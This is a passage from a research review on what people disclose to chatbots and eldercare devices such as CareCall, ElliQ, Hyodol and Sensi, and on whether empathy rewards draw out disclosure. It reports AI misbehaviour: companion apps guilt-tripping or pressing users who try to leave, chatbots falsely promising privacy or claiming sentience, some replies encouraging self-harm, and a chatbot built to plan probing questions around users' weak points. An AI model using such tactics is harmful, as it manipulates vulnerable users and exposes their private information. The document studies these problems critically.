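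The same versions raised people's sense that the model understood them by 10.3 points, but comfort rose only about a quarter as much. This suggests that feeling understood isn't the main reason people are willing to confide. Perhaps most people were already comfortable enough with any chatbot.

The topic made a larger difference. People discussing emotional topics were 6.7 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than those discussing political ones, and the gap grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth. This is the clearest sign of change over time in any of these trials, and it fits the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes it easier to confide again. The gap may also reflect that people debating policy had little occasion to share anything personal and rated their comfort accordingly.

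These results all concern comfort. Kirk and colleagues did not report how much people revealed, and in the trial by Cox and colleagues people became more comfortable but did not write significantly more. To find out whether people also revealed more, someone could score the Kirk team's conversations for disclosure, as Fang and colleagues did with theirs.

Moderately relationship-seeking versions of the model had the strongest effects. Attachment to the model peaked when the researchers multiplied the vector by 0.5, and the most relationship-seeking version put some people off. Kirk's team also scored 100 models from different companies and found that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a version with a multiplier of about 0.3, which is fairly close to the most effective level. Scores had risen since 2023.

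### Do personal conversations earn better ratings?

Kirk's trial also gives some evidence on whether disclosure raises a reward. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, they could compare ratings of personal and impersonal conversations. After the first session, people who had discussed emotional subjects rated the model 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging. A company that trained a chatbot on ratings like these, collected after a single conversation, would give it a slight incentive to steer conversations towards the user's private life.

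The incentive to draw out personal disclosure depends on what the company asks users to rate, and when. Averaged over the month, people rated emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones, and they no longer found them significantly more engaging. A reward based on helpfulness, or on ratings from long-standing users, might therefore discourage a model from seeking disclosure. The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

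The comparison is an imperfect test of disclosure because people can discuss their careers without revealing much. Also, in the political conversations the model argued for a set position, which may have made it less likeable.

People who spent a month talking to the model about emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To judge whether this was harm, Kirk's team looked at a separate group who had talked to the model only once. The people who discussed emotional subjects ended up much like that group, while those who discussed politics had improved. The researchers therefore suspect that the first group missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed, though they had not assigned people at random between the two studies. They also note that the model was a general-purpose assistant, and that one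 designed for therapy might do better.

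## Conversation logs, behaviour tests and interviews

In the trials, researchers chose the chatbot and often the topic. Other researchers have studied logs of ordinary use to find out what people tell chatbots when nobody has arranged the conversation. They have also sent test messages to released chatbots and interviewed people about why they confide in them. Most of these studies measure how much users disclose or how attached a chatbot acts, and far fewer record whether the chatbot asked first.

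### What people tell ordinary assistants

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's creators gave people free access to the chatbots in return for permission to share what they typed. Mireshghallah's team sampled 5,000 English conversations, one per internet address so that heavy users would not dominate, and had GPT-4 label the task and any sensitive topic in each. They also used commercial software to look for identifying details such as names, email addresses and bank numbers.

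The software found identifying details in over 70% of queries, even though WildChat's creators had already tried to remove those details. Almost 15% of queries mentioned something sensitive, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that this kind of software is not built to detect.

Much of the 70% is not self-disclosure. The software counts the names of organisations and other people, and it can't distinguish real people from fictional characters. It found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, presumably because people paste in whole documents. The 15% is a closer measure of self-disclosure, but it is also imperfect. The researchers treat requests for erotic stories as revealing the user's own preferences, which is often reasonable but sometimes wrong.

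Some users clearly confided in the chatbot. One wrote, "hi i'm feeling lonely, my parents are going through a divorce right now". This reads like an opening message, and if so, the chatbot had not yet said anything that could have drawn it out. The results by task leave out general chitchat, where confiding might well begin, because GPT-4's labels for that category were too unreliable.

Disclosure rates are lower in newer logs. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants revealed personal data in 35% of their ChatGPT conversations and 22% of turns. The two studies had different users and units, so the lower figures don't show that people have become twice as careful since WildChat. The rate in the newer study was above 50% when people were looking for jobs or drafting emails, tasks that need names and personal history.

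Health disclosures follow a similar pattern. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations contained a health disclosure. About a sixth of these concerned current symptoms such as pain or a rash, and the second-largest group covered diet, exercise, sleep and supplements. Many of these disclosures were probably needed, since a chatbot can hardly advise on a rash without a description of it.

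*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) sorts 1,242,109 user messages into twenty types of disclosure. Direct statements of age (1.5%), gender (0.3%) and sexual orientation (0.1%) were rare, and people mostly revealed who they were through context. One group of users shared personal content in their first interactions, before any relationship with the chatbot could form.

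The logs therefore suggest that people disclose a great deal because of the tasks they want done, and an empathy reward isn't needed to explain this. However, these overall rates could easily hide a change in emotional conversations, which are a small part of the total. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship. If warmer replies doubled the rate of disclosure in those conversations from 35% to 70%, the rate across all conversations would rise by only about one percentage point.

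### Very long conversations

At the opposite extreme, Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and journalists had already reported on some of them. Every log showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had found a way to travel faster than light. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.

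The team defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing isolation or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a Google model label every message. They then asked which kinds predicted that a conversation would go on for longer. In simplified form, their regression was

log(messages remaining) = *a* + *b* × (1 if the message is of that kind, otherwise 0) + *c* × (relative position).

A message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, more than doubled the predicted number of remaining messages. The multiplier is *e*<sup>*b*</sup>, which exceeds 2 when *b* is above about 0.69. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient also predicted longer conversations.

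The regression cannot show that romance made people stay, because its last term is relative position, or how far through the conversation a message comes. At the same relative position, a message can have more messages left only if the whole conversation was longer. For example, a message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages left, while one halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500. The result therefore shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations. It would look much the same if people talked for days for some other reason and romance developed during that time.

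Moore and colleagues call the finding a correlation and say romance could either promote heavy use or result from it. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". The sample is also skewed, because one participant supplied 31% of the messages.

None of the 28 labels covers whether the chatbot asked a personal question or invited the user to say more. So even if romance did prolong the conversations, this would not show that the chatbot was seeking disclosure.

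The researchers did examine what followed certain messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. But the calculation starts from the user's message, so it doesn't show who first raised the subject. The same method would work well for studying elicitation. Researchers could label the chatbot's personal questions, then check whether users were more likely to mention a diagnosis or their loneliness soon afterwards, since labels for both already exist. Moore's team released their labelling tool but not the full logs, so others would need their own conversations.

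One label, for messages in which a chatbot misrepresents its abilities, partly covers the privacy problem because it includes promises to keep information private, which a chatbot can't guarantee. Messages with this label also predicted longer conversations. But the label covers many other false claims, such as claims of physical actions, and the Google model's labels often differed from the human checkers', so the number of false promises of privacy is unknown.

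The logs also contain disclosures that should not be discouraged. The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The immediate danger to these users was a harmful reply rather than a leak of their messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

### Testing released chatbots

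Researchers can isolate a chatbot's own habits by sending many chatbots the same messages. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours related to companionship and sent them to Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude-4. They classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all four models, though the models differed in which sensitive subjects they handled more carefully.

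A reply such as "I'll always be here for you" can encourage attachment even though it contains no question or request. The result matters for disclosure mainly because people disclose more to those they like, as Collins and Miller's meta-analysis found. All four models are also old by late-2026 standards.

De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a GPT model play a human user on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After the app had replied four times, the simulated user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses to these farewells per app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some responses implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and others ignored the goodbye.

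Another of the six tactics was asking questions to press the user to respond. This is direct evidence that companion apps sometimes use questions to keep people talking, a claim that previously rested on argument and on simulated travel bookings. However, the coders recorded the pressure to respond, not what the questions were about. Someone who answers "Why are you going so soon?" may reveal something personal, but any answer would keep the conversation going.

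Four exchanges are too few for a user to confide much. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) built longer conversations in *Beyond Small Talk*, controlling how much the simulated user revealed at every turn. They defined four levels of disclosure, plus small talk with no disclosure. One simulated user, a designer, mentions sketches for a new device at the first level and a love of handling prototypes at the second. At the third, the designer wonders whether a promotion is really desirable, and at the fourth admits to feeling like "a fraud waiting to be exposed".

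The method compares how models reply to equally deep disclosures that follow different conversation histories. One simulated user might work up gradually to a painful admission, while another makes painful admissions throughout. The researchers ran 126 conversations with each model for each pattern of disclosure. They scored the replies using *INTIMA* and two other tests, one for human-like behaviour and one for sycophancy.

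The models' replies depended on the history as well as the current disclosure. The differences showed up especially in whether a model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation, and they seemed to reflect how much deep disclosure had accumulated rather than its order or any single admission. To see how long the effect lasted, the team had users confide and then return to shallow talk. They compared the replies with those in conversations that had been shallow throughout, and calculated

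*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = Δ<sub>*t*</sub> / Δ<sub>7</sub>,

where Δ<sub>7</sub> is the difference at turn 7, when they first measured it, and Δ<sub>*t*</sub> is the difference at a later turn. Most of the differences were smaller after four shallow turns but still detectable. A user who confides something and then changes the subject may therefore go on getting different replies for a while, even without a memory feature.

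The team also compared eight models with human supporters in an existing collection of emotional support conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from the human supporters most consistently when users stepped back from disclosure, rather than when they opened up. Responses at that point can help identify prying, because a considerate listener usually lets someone retreat instead of trying to get them talking again.

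These results do not show that the models pried. The three tests score qualities such as companionship and sycophancy, and a model can differ from a person on those without asking anything. The human supporters were also talking to different people, whom the researchers matched to the simulated users by how they disclosed. Counting the personal questions in replies that follow a retreat would be a simple and valuable addition.

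Cuadra, Wang and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Empathy?* (2024) that language models could display empathy but were worse than people at interpreting and exploring a user's experience, which suggests that chatbots might ask too little. Later evidence suggests that this is no longer true. ChatGPT's text conversations in the month-long trial by Fang's team contained many personal questions, and the RLVER training made invitations to vent more common. Neither study compared the chatbot with people, so they do not show whether current models explore someone's experience well or only ask about it more often.

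### What people mean by empathy

For their interviews, Cao and colleagues recruited 21 Americans in the summer of 2025 without mentioning privacy, to avoid attracting people already worried about it. They asked what empathy meant before asking how it affected what people shared.

| Component of empathy | What participants meant | Did they see it in chatbots? | Reported effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
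| Understanding | Grasping someone's thoughts, situation or emotions accurately | Yes | People felt seen and gave more background |
| Resonating | Feeling emotions that match the other person's | Mostly not | Its absence made some less embarrassed and put others off |
| Caring | Feeling real concern | Mostly not | Same as for resonating |
| Expressing | Showing support in words and tone, without judging | Yes | Built trust and lowered people's guard |
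| Helping | Giving practical advice, or disagreeing when necessary | Yes | Gave people a reason to supply details |

People can't observe understanding directly, so participants in the first row inferred it from what the chatbot did, including remembering details and asking insightful follow-up questions. If the people who rate chatbots judge in the same way, they already give credit for asking questions when they score empathy. The incentive to ask questions would then apply even when the rater sees only a single reply and the user never answers.

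Participants often wanted those questions. One hoped a chatbot would ask what had happened and why he felt as he did before it slowly offered suggestions. Another sometimes wanted only to vent and have someone agree. Cao and colleagues infer that validation probably requires less personal information than tailored advice. If someone is venting and wants sympathy, a chatbot does not need to ask questions that gather material for advice, however kindly it words them.

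The lack of real caring affected people in opposite ways. One participant could tell ChatGPT embarrassing things because it was a computer program. Another said she would be less open about her trauma if a chatbot seemed fake or robotic. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether people confide in machines because the machines seem social or because they seem unable to judge. Each explanation may be right about different people.

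A few participants (between one and five, in the paper's terms) assumed that an empathetic chatbot would also protect their data better. One thought the makers of Flourish, a chatbot he found empathetic, would make security a priority, and said he would share more personal details with it than with ChatGPT. But a chatbot's empathetic manner is no evidence of how its maker stores data. Similarly, in the trial by Zhan's team, a sympathetic chatbot that sought personal data aroused little suspicion.

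Empathy could also backfire. When a chatbot failed at a task and then responded to the user's frustration, a few participants felt that it was trying to manage their reaction instead of fixing the problem. One called this manipulative, and another said it made her less open. A company that wanted more disclosure would therefore gain little by adding sympathy to a chatbot that didn't work.

A few participants used only text because they thought that talking aloud made it too easy to give things away. However, people in the trial by Fang's team disclosed more in text than by voice. The participants might be right about themselves, but the conflict is a reason not to treat self-reports as a measurement of disclosure.

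The headline result also relies on participants' own accounts. Almost all of them (between 16 and 20 people) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. But the researchers had asked them directly about this kind of sharing, and none of them could know what they would have told a colder chatbot. One participant said that people let down their guard and share identifying information "without even knowing it". If he is right, interviews will miss some of the disclosures that matter most.

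The sample also can't show how common any of this is. Cao's team accepted only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, and all 21 said they used chatbots for therapy or companionship. This excluded people who find a sympathetic chatbot irritating and tell it nothing.

### Trusting the companion but not the company

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, ten of whom mainly used Replika. They asked about both audiences that Taheri and Carrington's team described, the conversation partner and the company behind it.

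Users felt safe from gossip because the companion didn't know anyone in their lives. One said there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Many were warier of the company, and withheld full names, photos and social security numbers, or gave false names and spare email addresses. They talked much more freely about their feelings, health and family troubles, and one reasoned that text could not really be traced back to her.

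This strategy protects a person's identity better than it protects the content, and it may not protect identity well either. *Inferential Privacy Leakage* found that people reveal who they are mostly through context. Someone who withholds her surname but describes her job, her town and her mother's illness may still be easy to recognise.

Disclosure usually deepened with time. One user began with basic facts and shared more as the companion began to seem more human, and several said their companion's memory of earlier conversations led them to reveal more than they had intended. Without being prompted, users also came to see their disclosures as an investment, because telling the companion more improved its conversation and support.

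Memory also made several people worry more about the company losing their conversations than about it holding too much data. Someone who thinks of those conversations as the basis of a relationship might see a policy of automatic deletion as a threat.

Some users contrasted companions with general assistants. One was more careful with ChatGPT, which he described as a "very intelligent box", than with a companion that seemed to have an identity. A companion's personality may draw out disclosure, or people may open a companion app when they already want to confide. Chiu and Foote cannot distinguish between these explanations because they sought out users with experience of disclosing to companions, although they included a few who said they never shared private information.

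### A chatbot with hidden goals

In most interview studies, researchers don't know whether the chatbot was designed to draw people out. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, avoided this problem by building their own chatbot, "Day", to be friendly and to elicit personal information effectively. Twenty-two adults talked to it over several weeks.

Before each session, a Google model read the whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile of the user, notes on how to talk to them, and goals for the next conversation. One goal was to understand the roots of a user's guilt and how it affected their relationships. An Anthropic model, given all three, then wrote the replies. For part of the study, Day had instructions to stay on a subject and ask probing questions. For the rest, it moved on quickly to learn something new about the user.

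Day shows that a chatbot with the right instructions can plan its questions around a person's weak points, and it shows how this feels to the person. But Day was not trained with an empathy reward, so it is not evidence of what such a reward produces.

Half of the participants sometimes felt that Day had its own agenda, mainly because of its questions. One felt pushed and wanted time to catch her breath. Another thought Day was "a lot better than people" at asking follow-up questions. Thirteen became more confident and forthcoming when Day remembered details about them, and eight deliberately limited what they revealed.

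Even people who noticed the questioning did not guess how much planning was behind it. When the researchers showed them the profiles and goals, all 22 reinterpreted their conversations. One concluded that "Day was the mastermind of our conversation", and another said he would rather not know in future, because he would keep looking for hooks. More than half wanted some control over how far Day could probe.

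The participants spent an average of 3.4 hours chatting, about five times the required minimum. It is unclear whether Day's technique was the reason, because the study had no ordinary chatbot for comparison and the researchers switched between the two sets of instructions by date instead of assigning them at random. The setting may also have encouraged disclosure. One participant felt that she was supposed to reveal more of herself because the research was about people's values.

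The researchers told participants to talk as if they were in a coffee shop where anyone might overhear, and later showed them anonymised excerpts from one another's chats. One woman had nevertheless told Day things about her relationship that she kept from her friends, and said that Day could "take my secrets to the grave".

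## Talking devices that monitor older people

Cities, care agencies and families install talking devices for older people both to keep them company and to let a relative or care worker know how they are. People who confide in a companion chatbot, by contrast, mostly hope that nobody else will read what they write. If an older woman tells the device that she has stopped eating and nobody hears about it, the device has failed at one of its two purposes. Because disclosure is intended here, eldercare shows what designers do when they openly want people to talk. It also makes unneeded disclosure harder to define. A chat about the weather doesn't require her to mention her appetite, but collecting that information is part of the service's purpose.

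### From a phone call to a dashboard

Researchers have studied one of these services in detail, CLOVA CareCall from the South Korean internet company NAVER. The first version, described in *CareCall* (2020), phoned people in quarantine twice a day during the COVID-19 pandemic to ask yes-or-no questions about their symptoms, and did not offer companionship. In November 2021 a district of Busan began using a new version, built on a large language model, to call people who live alone. It was a response to a Korean law on preventing lonely deaths, in which people die at home without anyone noticing.

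Suppose a man tells CareCall that his chest hurt all night. Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023) describe what happens to a call in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*.

1. The system phones him once or twice a week and chats for two or three minutes in a female voice.
2. Software transcribes each answer, and the language model writes a reply that continues the conversation.
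3. After the call, other software marks his meals, sleep, general health, outings and exercise as positive, negative or unknown. It also looks for signs of an emergency, such as chest pain.
4. The results appear on a web dashboard, where a worker can also play the recording.
5. The worker phones him to check and, if something is wrong, reports it to the officials responsible for his care.

Users gave informed consent before they enrolled, and the terms covered collecting health information through the conversations.

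By August 2024, CareCall had 30,000 users, twice as many as a year earlier, in 128 cities, counties and districts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026) reports that the Japanese city of Izumo has since arranged to adopt it and that NAVER was promoting it to other Japanese local governments in May 2026.

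The most quoted evidence that the calls comfort people is a survey NAVER (2022) publicised, in which 90% of users in the Busan pilot said they felt comforted. The academic studies are much more informative but not fully independent either. Jo worked on them as a research intern at NAVER's AI laboratory, and some co-authors were NAVER employees.

### The people who listen

In the summer of 2022, Seoul used CareCall to monitor 301 middle-aged people living alone, most of them on very low incomes. The city hired 14 part-time workers through an enterprise that employs retired people and had them check the recordings for signs of trouble. Jo and Epstein's team observed focus groups with 14 users and interviewed five users, five of the workers and ten developers.

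Some users found the machine easier to talk to than a person. One was more comfortable with it "because it's not a human and doesn't have feelings", and another felt sorry for the overworked official who had to phone at weekends. People in earlier experiments felt similar relief when they believed only a computer was listening. But workers could play back all of these users' calls, and one worker said he now had a pretty good understanding of each person's circumstances.

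Other users clearly had the second listener in mind. They asked CareCall for free lunches, someone to go with them to the doctor, or help with a broken refrigerator. One repeatedly told it about being ill and short of money and asked to talk to a person who could help, but CareCall could only suggest seeing a doctor.

How much these disclosures helped users depended on who heard them. In some municipalities, welfare officers did the monitoring, and they enrolled a user in a free meal programme after hearing of the need. The part-time workers in Seoul could only sympathise and pass requests on, so users there gave up the same privacy for less help.

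The recordings did reveal serious problems. Two workers discovered that users had been in hospital and contacted them to offer support. Many users hoped CareCall would also call an ambulance if they collapsed. The developers decided not to promise that because they feared the system would miss a case.

### What memory added

The first language-model version of CareCall kept no information between calls. It asked people with severe back pain whether they had been exercising, which embarrassed the workers who had to listen. NAVER added memory in September 2022. After each call, a language model summarises what the user said about health, meals, sleep, pets and places they visit. The system deletes anything out of date and gives the chatbot the rest for the next call, so it can ask questions such as "How does your leg feel?"

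Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared 66 people whose version had memory with 81 whose version did not. They took each person's first ten weeks of calls, 1,252 in all, and coded every exchange for what the user revealed. The table shows how many times each kind of remark came up per 100 calls. All the differences are statistically significant.

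| What the user said | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a health problem | 59 | 27 |
| Whether they were seeing a doctor or taking medication | 85 | 45 |
| Details of treatment | 32 | 13 |
| Feelings about their health | 14 | 7 |
| Details of meals | 18 | 4 |
| Whether they slept well | 33 | 50 |
| Details of physical activity | 12 | 22 |
| Thanks to the chatbot | 88 | 50 |

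One man complained in his fourth call with CareCall that he was talking to an answering machine. In the sixth, it asked about his back pain, and by the ninth he was telling it about his psychiatric medication. Within the memory group, each additional reference to an earlier conversation was associated with a 7.7% rise in the number of details people gave per call.

Jo and Jeong's team left 27 people out of the comparison because CareCall had never brought up anything from memory with them. Those people had probably said little worth remembering, and the team did not remove similarly quiet people from the group without memory. This flaw, which the team does not discuss, exaggerates the effect of memory but can't account for all of it. If those 27 people had taken as many calls as the rest and never mentioned any details of their health, the rate with memory would still have been about 42 per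 100 calls, compared with 27 per 100 without it.

The researchers also did not randomise who got which version of CareCall. The two groups lived in different municipalities. One used the version without memory in spring 2022, and the other used the version with memory in the autumn and winter, when the public was hearing more about chatbots.

NAVER had retrained the model to use its memory, with example conversations that gave priority to health. The new version may simply have asked about health more often, which also makes it harder to tell whether empathy draws out disclosure. Calls were limited to 15 exchanges, so more questions about health would have left less room for other subjects. That fits the fall in remarks about sleep and exercise, although the researchers also counted some sleep problems as health problems. Nobody reported how many questions each version asked on each subject.

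Even a count might not separate the two influences, because "How does your leg feel?" is both a kind remark and a request for medical information. Users heard such questions as kind, and an 81-year-old woman said it felt "more caring than human beings" because even a family can't remember everything. If NAVER had trained CareCall on users' gratitude, these questions would probably have scored well, and the model would have learned to collect medical histories while being kind.

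### When remembering annoyed people

Jo and Jeong's team also interviewed nine users, aged 61 to 81. One man who took medication for high blood pressure thought it too personal when CareCall asked which type. He usually avoided such questions by saying he was doing all right, so he gave less information when the questions were more specific. Similarly, some people in the trial by Zhan's team gave false details to a chatbot that asked too directly.

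Another man wanted CareCall to pretend it knew nothing of his illnesses. He thought older people always have something wrong with them and saw no point in bringing it up. Other users showed similar irritation in the call logs. CareCall kept asking an 86-year-old woman about her back, and she kept answering that she was too old to get better. It also asked a woman who had lost most of her teeth how her teeth were.

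A human worker would probably notice that a subject was painful and drop it, or find another way to raise it. The researchers suspect that chatbots lack this foresight, and suggest telling the chatbot which subjects a person would rather avoid. They are more hesitant about letting users delete what it remembers, because the authorities might then miss a serious illness. That risk is real, but restricting deletion for this reason gives users the least control over their most sensitive information.

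### Choosing topics by what got people talking

NAVER's developers did not reward CareCall for seeking disclosure. The underlying model had not been trained with RLHF, and they trained it to imitate example conversations that another model had drafted and people had corrected. But they used disclosure as a sign of success when deciding what CareCall should remember.

The developers started with 721 calls from 100 users. They labelled a call positive if the user laughed, expressed gratitude or gave several detailed answers, and negative if the user got angry or ignored questions. In the positive calls, people talked in most detail about health, meals and sleep, and all three became memory topics. The developers also studied calls between officials and users, and asked the officials what they needed to know. They selected the topics by hand and only once, but the process resembles the selection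 that training on a reward makes repeatedly.

The difference is that the developers then removed some topics. Users had enjoyed talking about their families, and an early version remembered relatives, but the developers removed the topic because it was sensitive for people who lived alone. They also removed hobbies after some users objected to the questions. One said he lived from hand to mouth and couldn't afford a hobby. A system that learned only from the positive labels might well have kept asking about families, because the labels could record that people talked but not that the subject was sensitive.

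Another Korean service picks its questions at random, so it collects disclosures without learning which question gets a particular person to open up. In a registered trial, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults*, a language model phones people for 12 weeks and asks one to three questions per call, drawn from eight topics.

### A robot and a doll

ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It starts conversations itself, whereas CareCall does so only by phoning. It makes small talk, checks on the user's health, gives reminders and encourages contact with family. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* describes it as proactive and empathetic by design, and as a consumer device not meant for diagnosis. New York State's Office for the Aging began supplying it to isolated older residents in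 2022. Sweatman (2026) reports in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* that some American states now subsidise companion robots through public health programmes.

In a study of 173 people who used ElliQ for 30 days, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with it. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the robot helped, since some people will answer politely and others would have felt better anyway. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, which gives this figure, also notes that ElliQ's unprompted remarks surprised or annoyed some users.

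ElliQ learns from its users to personalise its suggestions, but the software is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how it learns. It could be learning which songs someone likes or which questions keep them talking. CareCall's developers explained their choices to researchers, but for ElliQ, only the company can say whether anything rewards disclosure.

Hyodol, a soft 20-inch doll from South Korea, acts like a grandchild. It reminds people to take their medication and then asks them to hold its hand. When a user comes home, it says that it has been waiting. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* describes a man who at first thought the doll was clever and later told it stories about his childhood.

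The doll's sensors collect information that its owner never tells it. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* reports an exploratory attempt to screen people for depression from how they used the doll, so that local health centres could follow up. The screen caught most people at risk but also raised many false alarms. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 15 of them at risk, a test that flagged 14 of those 15 and 40 of the others would give the health centre 54 names, about three quarters of them people who were not at risk.

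Nobody in that group would have disclosed anything. A person who agrees to a doll that gives medication reminders has not clearly agreed to be tested continuously for depression, and she can't protect herself the way the man with high blood pressure did, by keeping quiet.

Researchers disagree about how much Hyodol helps. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* cites a growing number of studies linking Hyodol to fewer depressive symptoms and better use of medication. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study in which loneliness and depression fell in some groups of users, but the declines were not statistically significant.

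### Listening without talking

Sensi, which American home-care agencies install, can expose a lot about people without drawing them out. Home Instead calls it a companion, but it works in the background. Home Instead's *Meet Sensi, Your Virtual Care Companion* describes small pods that send sound from the home to the company's servers. Software sorts the sound into categories and alerts the agency to falls, medication errors or a lack of companionship.

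SYNERGY HomeCare, which sells Sensi, promises in *Meet Sensi* that the device captures "only care-related events". The device's maker told ISRAEL21c, in *An AI monitor that aims to take care of our elderly relatives*, that nobody has access to the raw audio, only to short clips. But the journalist Steven Blum, who had Sensi installed for his 86-year-old father, said it picked up coughs, toilet flushes and "even snippets of private conversations" (quoted in Longreads, 2026).

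These accounts can all be true, since a cough may be a care-related event and a transcript is not raw audio. But weeks after the installation, Blum asked for the transcripts and "suddenly felt like a spy" as he read his father's conversations, according to the account reproduced in the University of Georgia's *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*. A promise about audio files did little to protect the father's privacy from his son.

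In The Hustle's *How age tech is keeping grandma out of a nursing home*, one man's father found his monitoring device "pretty weird" but "worth it". The father wanted to stay in his own home, and if the alternative is a care home, where staff walk in and out of the bedroom, a microphone may well be less intrusive.

### Who should hear it, and who can agree

*Comfort and Data Sharing With Artificial Companion Robots Among an Online Cohort* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports a June 2020 survey of 1,082 American adults with an average age of 64. Asked in the abstract, only 15% were at least somewhat comfortable with a companion robot recording their conversations, and 68.7% did not think such a robot would make them less lonely.

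Yet 52.8% said they would probably or definitely want it to read their facial expressions. The two questions were worded differently, so the gap is hard to measure exactly. The CareCall user who disliked hearing about his illnesses similarly wished the machine would judge from his voice whether he was well. People may find it less intrusive for a machine to notice their mood than to keep their words. The Hyodol screen suggests that they could be underestimating what a machine can work out from behaviour.

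Respondents most often wanted the data to go to themselves, a partner or a doctor. Part-time workers for the city and home-care agencies are not among those preferred recipients. In terms of contextual integrity, many people accept the device but object to who receives the data. However, most respondents had presumably never lived with such a robot, and the Korean users who looked forward to their calls might have answered the same way beforehand.

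Longreads asks whether an 86-year-old can fully understand what he is agreeing to. Age is only part of the problem, since Blum, who chose the device, seems to have understood it only when he read the transcripts.

Dementia makes the problem much worse, because a person may understand the device on the day it arrives and forget a month later that it reports to anyone. The people most attracted to a robot companion may also be the least able to remember this. In an older study of attitudes, *Are we ready for robots that care for us?*, 39.5% of people with mild cognitive impairment were interested in a robot's company, compared with 28.2% of healthy older adults. Those with impairment also tended to see the robot as a confidant.

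Relatives can sign a consent form on someone's behalf, but that doesn't correct the person's false belief about who is listening. A woman who believes that a talking doll is her grandchild tells it things with expectations that nobody has agreed to meet. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) treated deception in dementia as a separate ethical question and asked 825 people about it.

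According to KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera*, American states typically require the consent of the person being recorded. It is less clear whether collecting activity data from sensors requires consent.

Some Korean officials asked NAVER to add dementia screening questions to CareCall, which would have turned a friendly call into a medical test. The developers refused because in 2022 they couldn't guarantee that the model would ask a particular question. Current models follow such instructions far more reliably, so that limitation is no longer a good reason for a city to forgo screening.

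### Company and exposure

Some evidence for these devices comes from outside the vendors' surveys. The scoping review that covers Hyodol also describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression changed significantly more favourably in that half. Such studies are small and short, and *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that in the few longer ones, early improvements shrank or vanished. *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (Grover and Burt, 2026) reports that the University of Texas Medical Branch was assembling experts in October 2026 to evaluate tools for isolated older people, so better independent evidence may follow.

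The safety benefits are more plausible but harder to measure. Asia Business Daily credits CareCall with saving people in crisis, including someone in the city of Suncheon after a welfare officer spotted the signs. No one has published how many emergencies the service missed, or how many an ordinary weekly call from a person would have caught.

Safety also requires less conversation than companionship. Smart City Korea (2024) reports that on the Korean island of Jeju, speakers in older people's homes connect them to the emergency services when they call out for help. A device that responds to a few phrases doesn't need to know a person's life story. But people get relief from loneliness by talking freely, which also reveals the most to whoever is monitoring them.

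A human carer also sees and overhears a great deal. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* reviews the argument that a robot, having no interests of its own, may intrude less than a person would. This argument is persuasive about embarrassment but much less so about records, because a home help may forget a family secret she overhears or keep it to herself, while a recording stays available to whoever has access.

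A companion robot may outlast its owner. Sweatman reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is studying what should happen to the robot, and to the secrets stored in it, after the owner dies. Xie says nobody knows yet, and is asking older people what they would want.

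## What companion services collect, keep and sell

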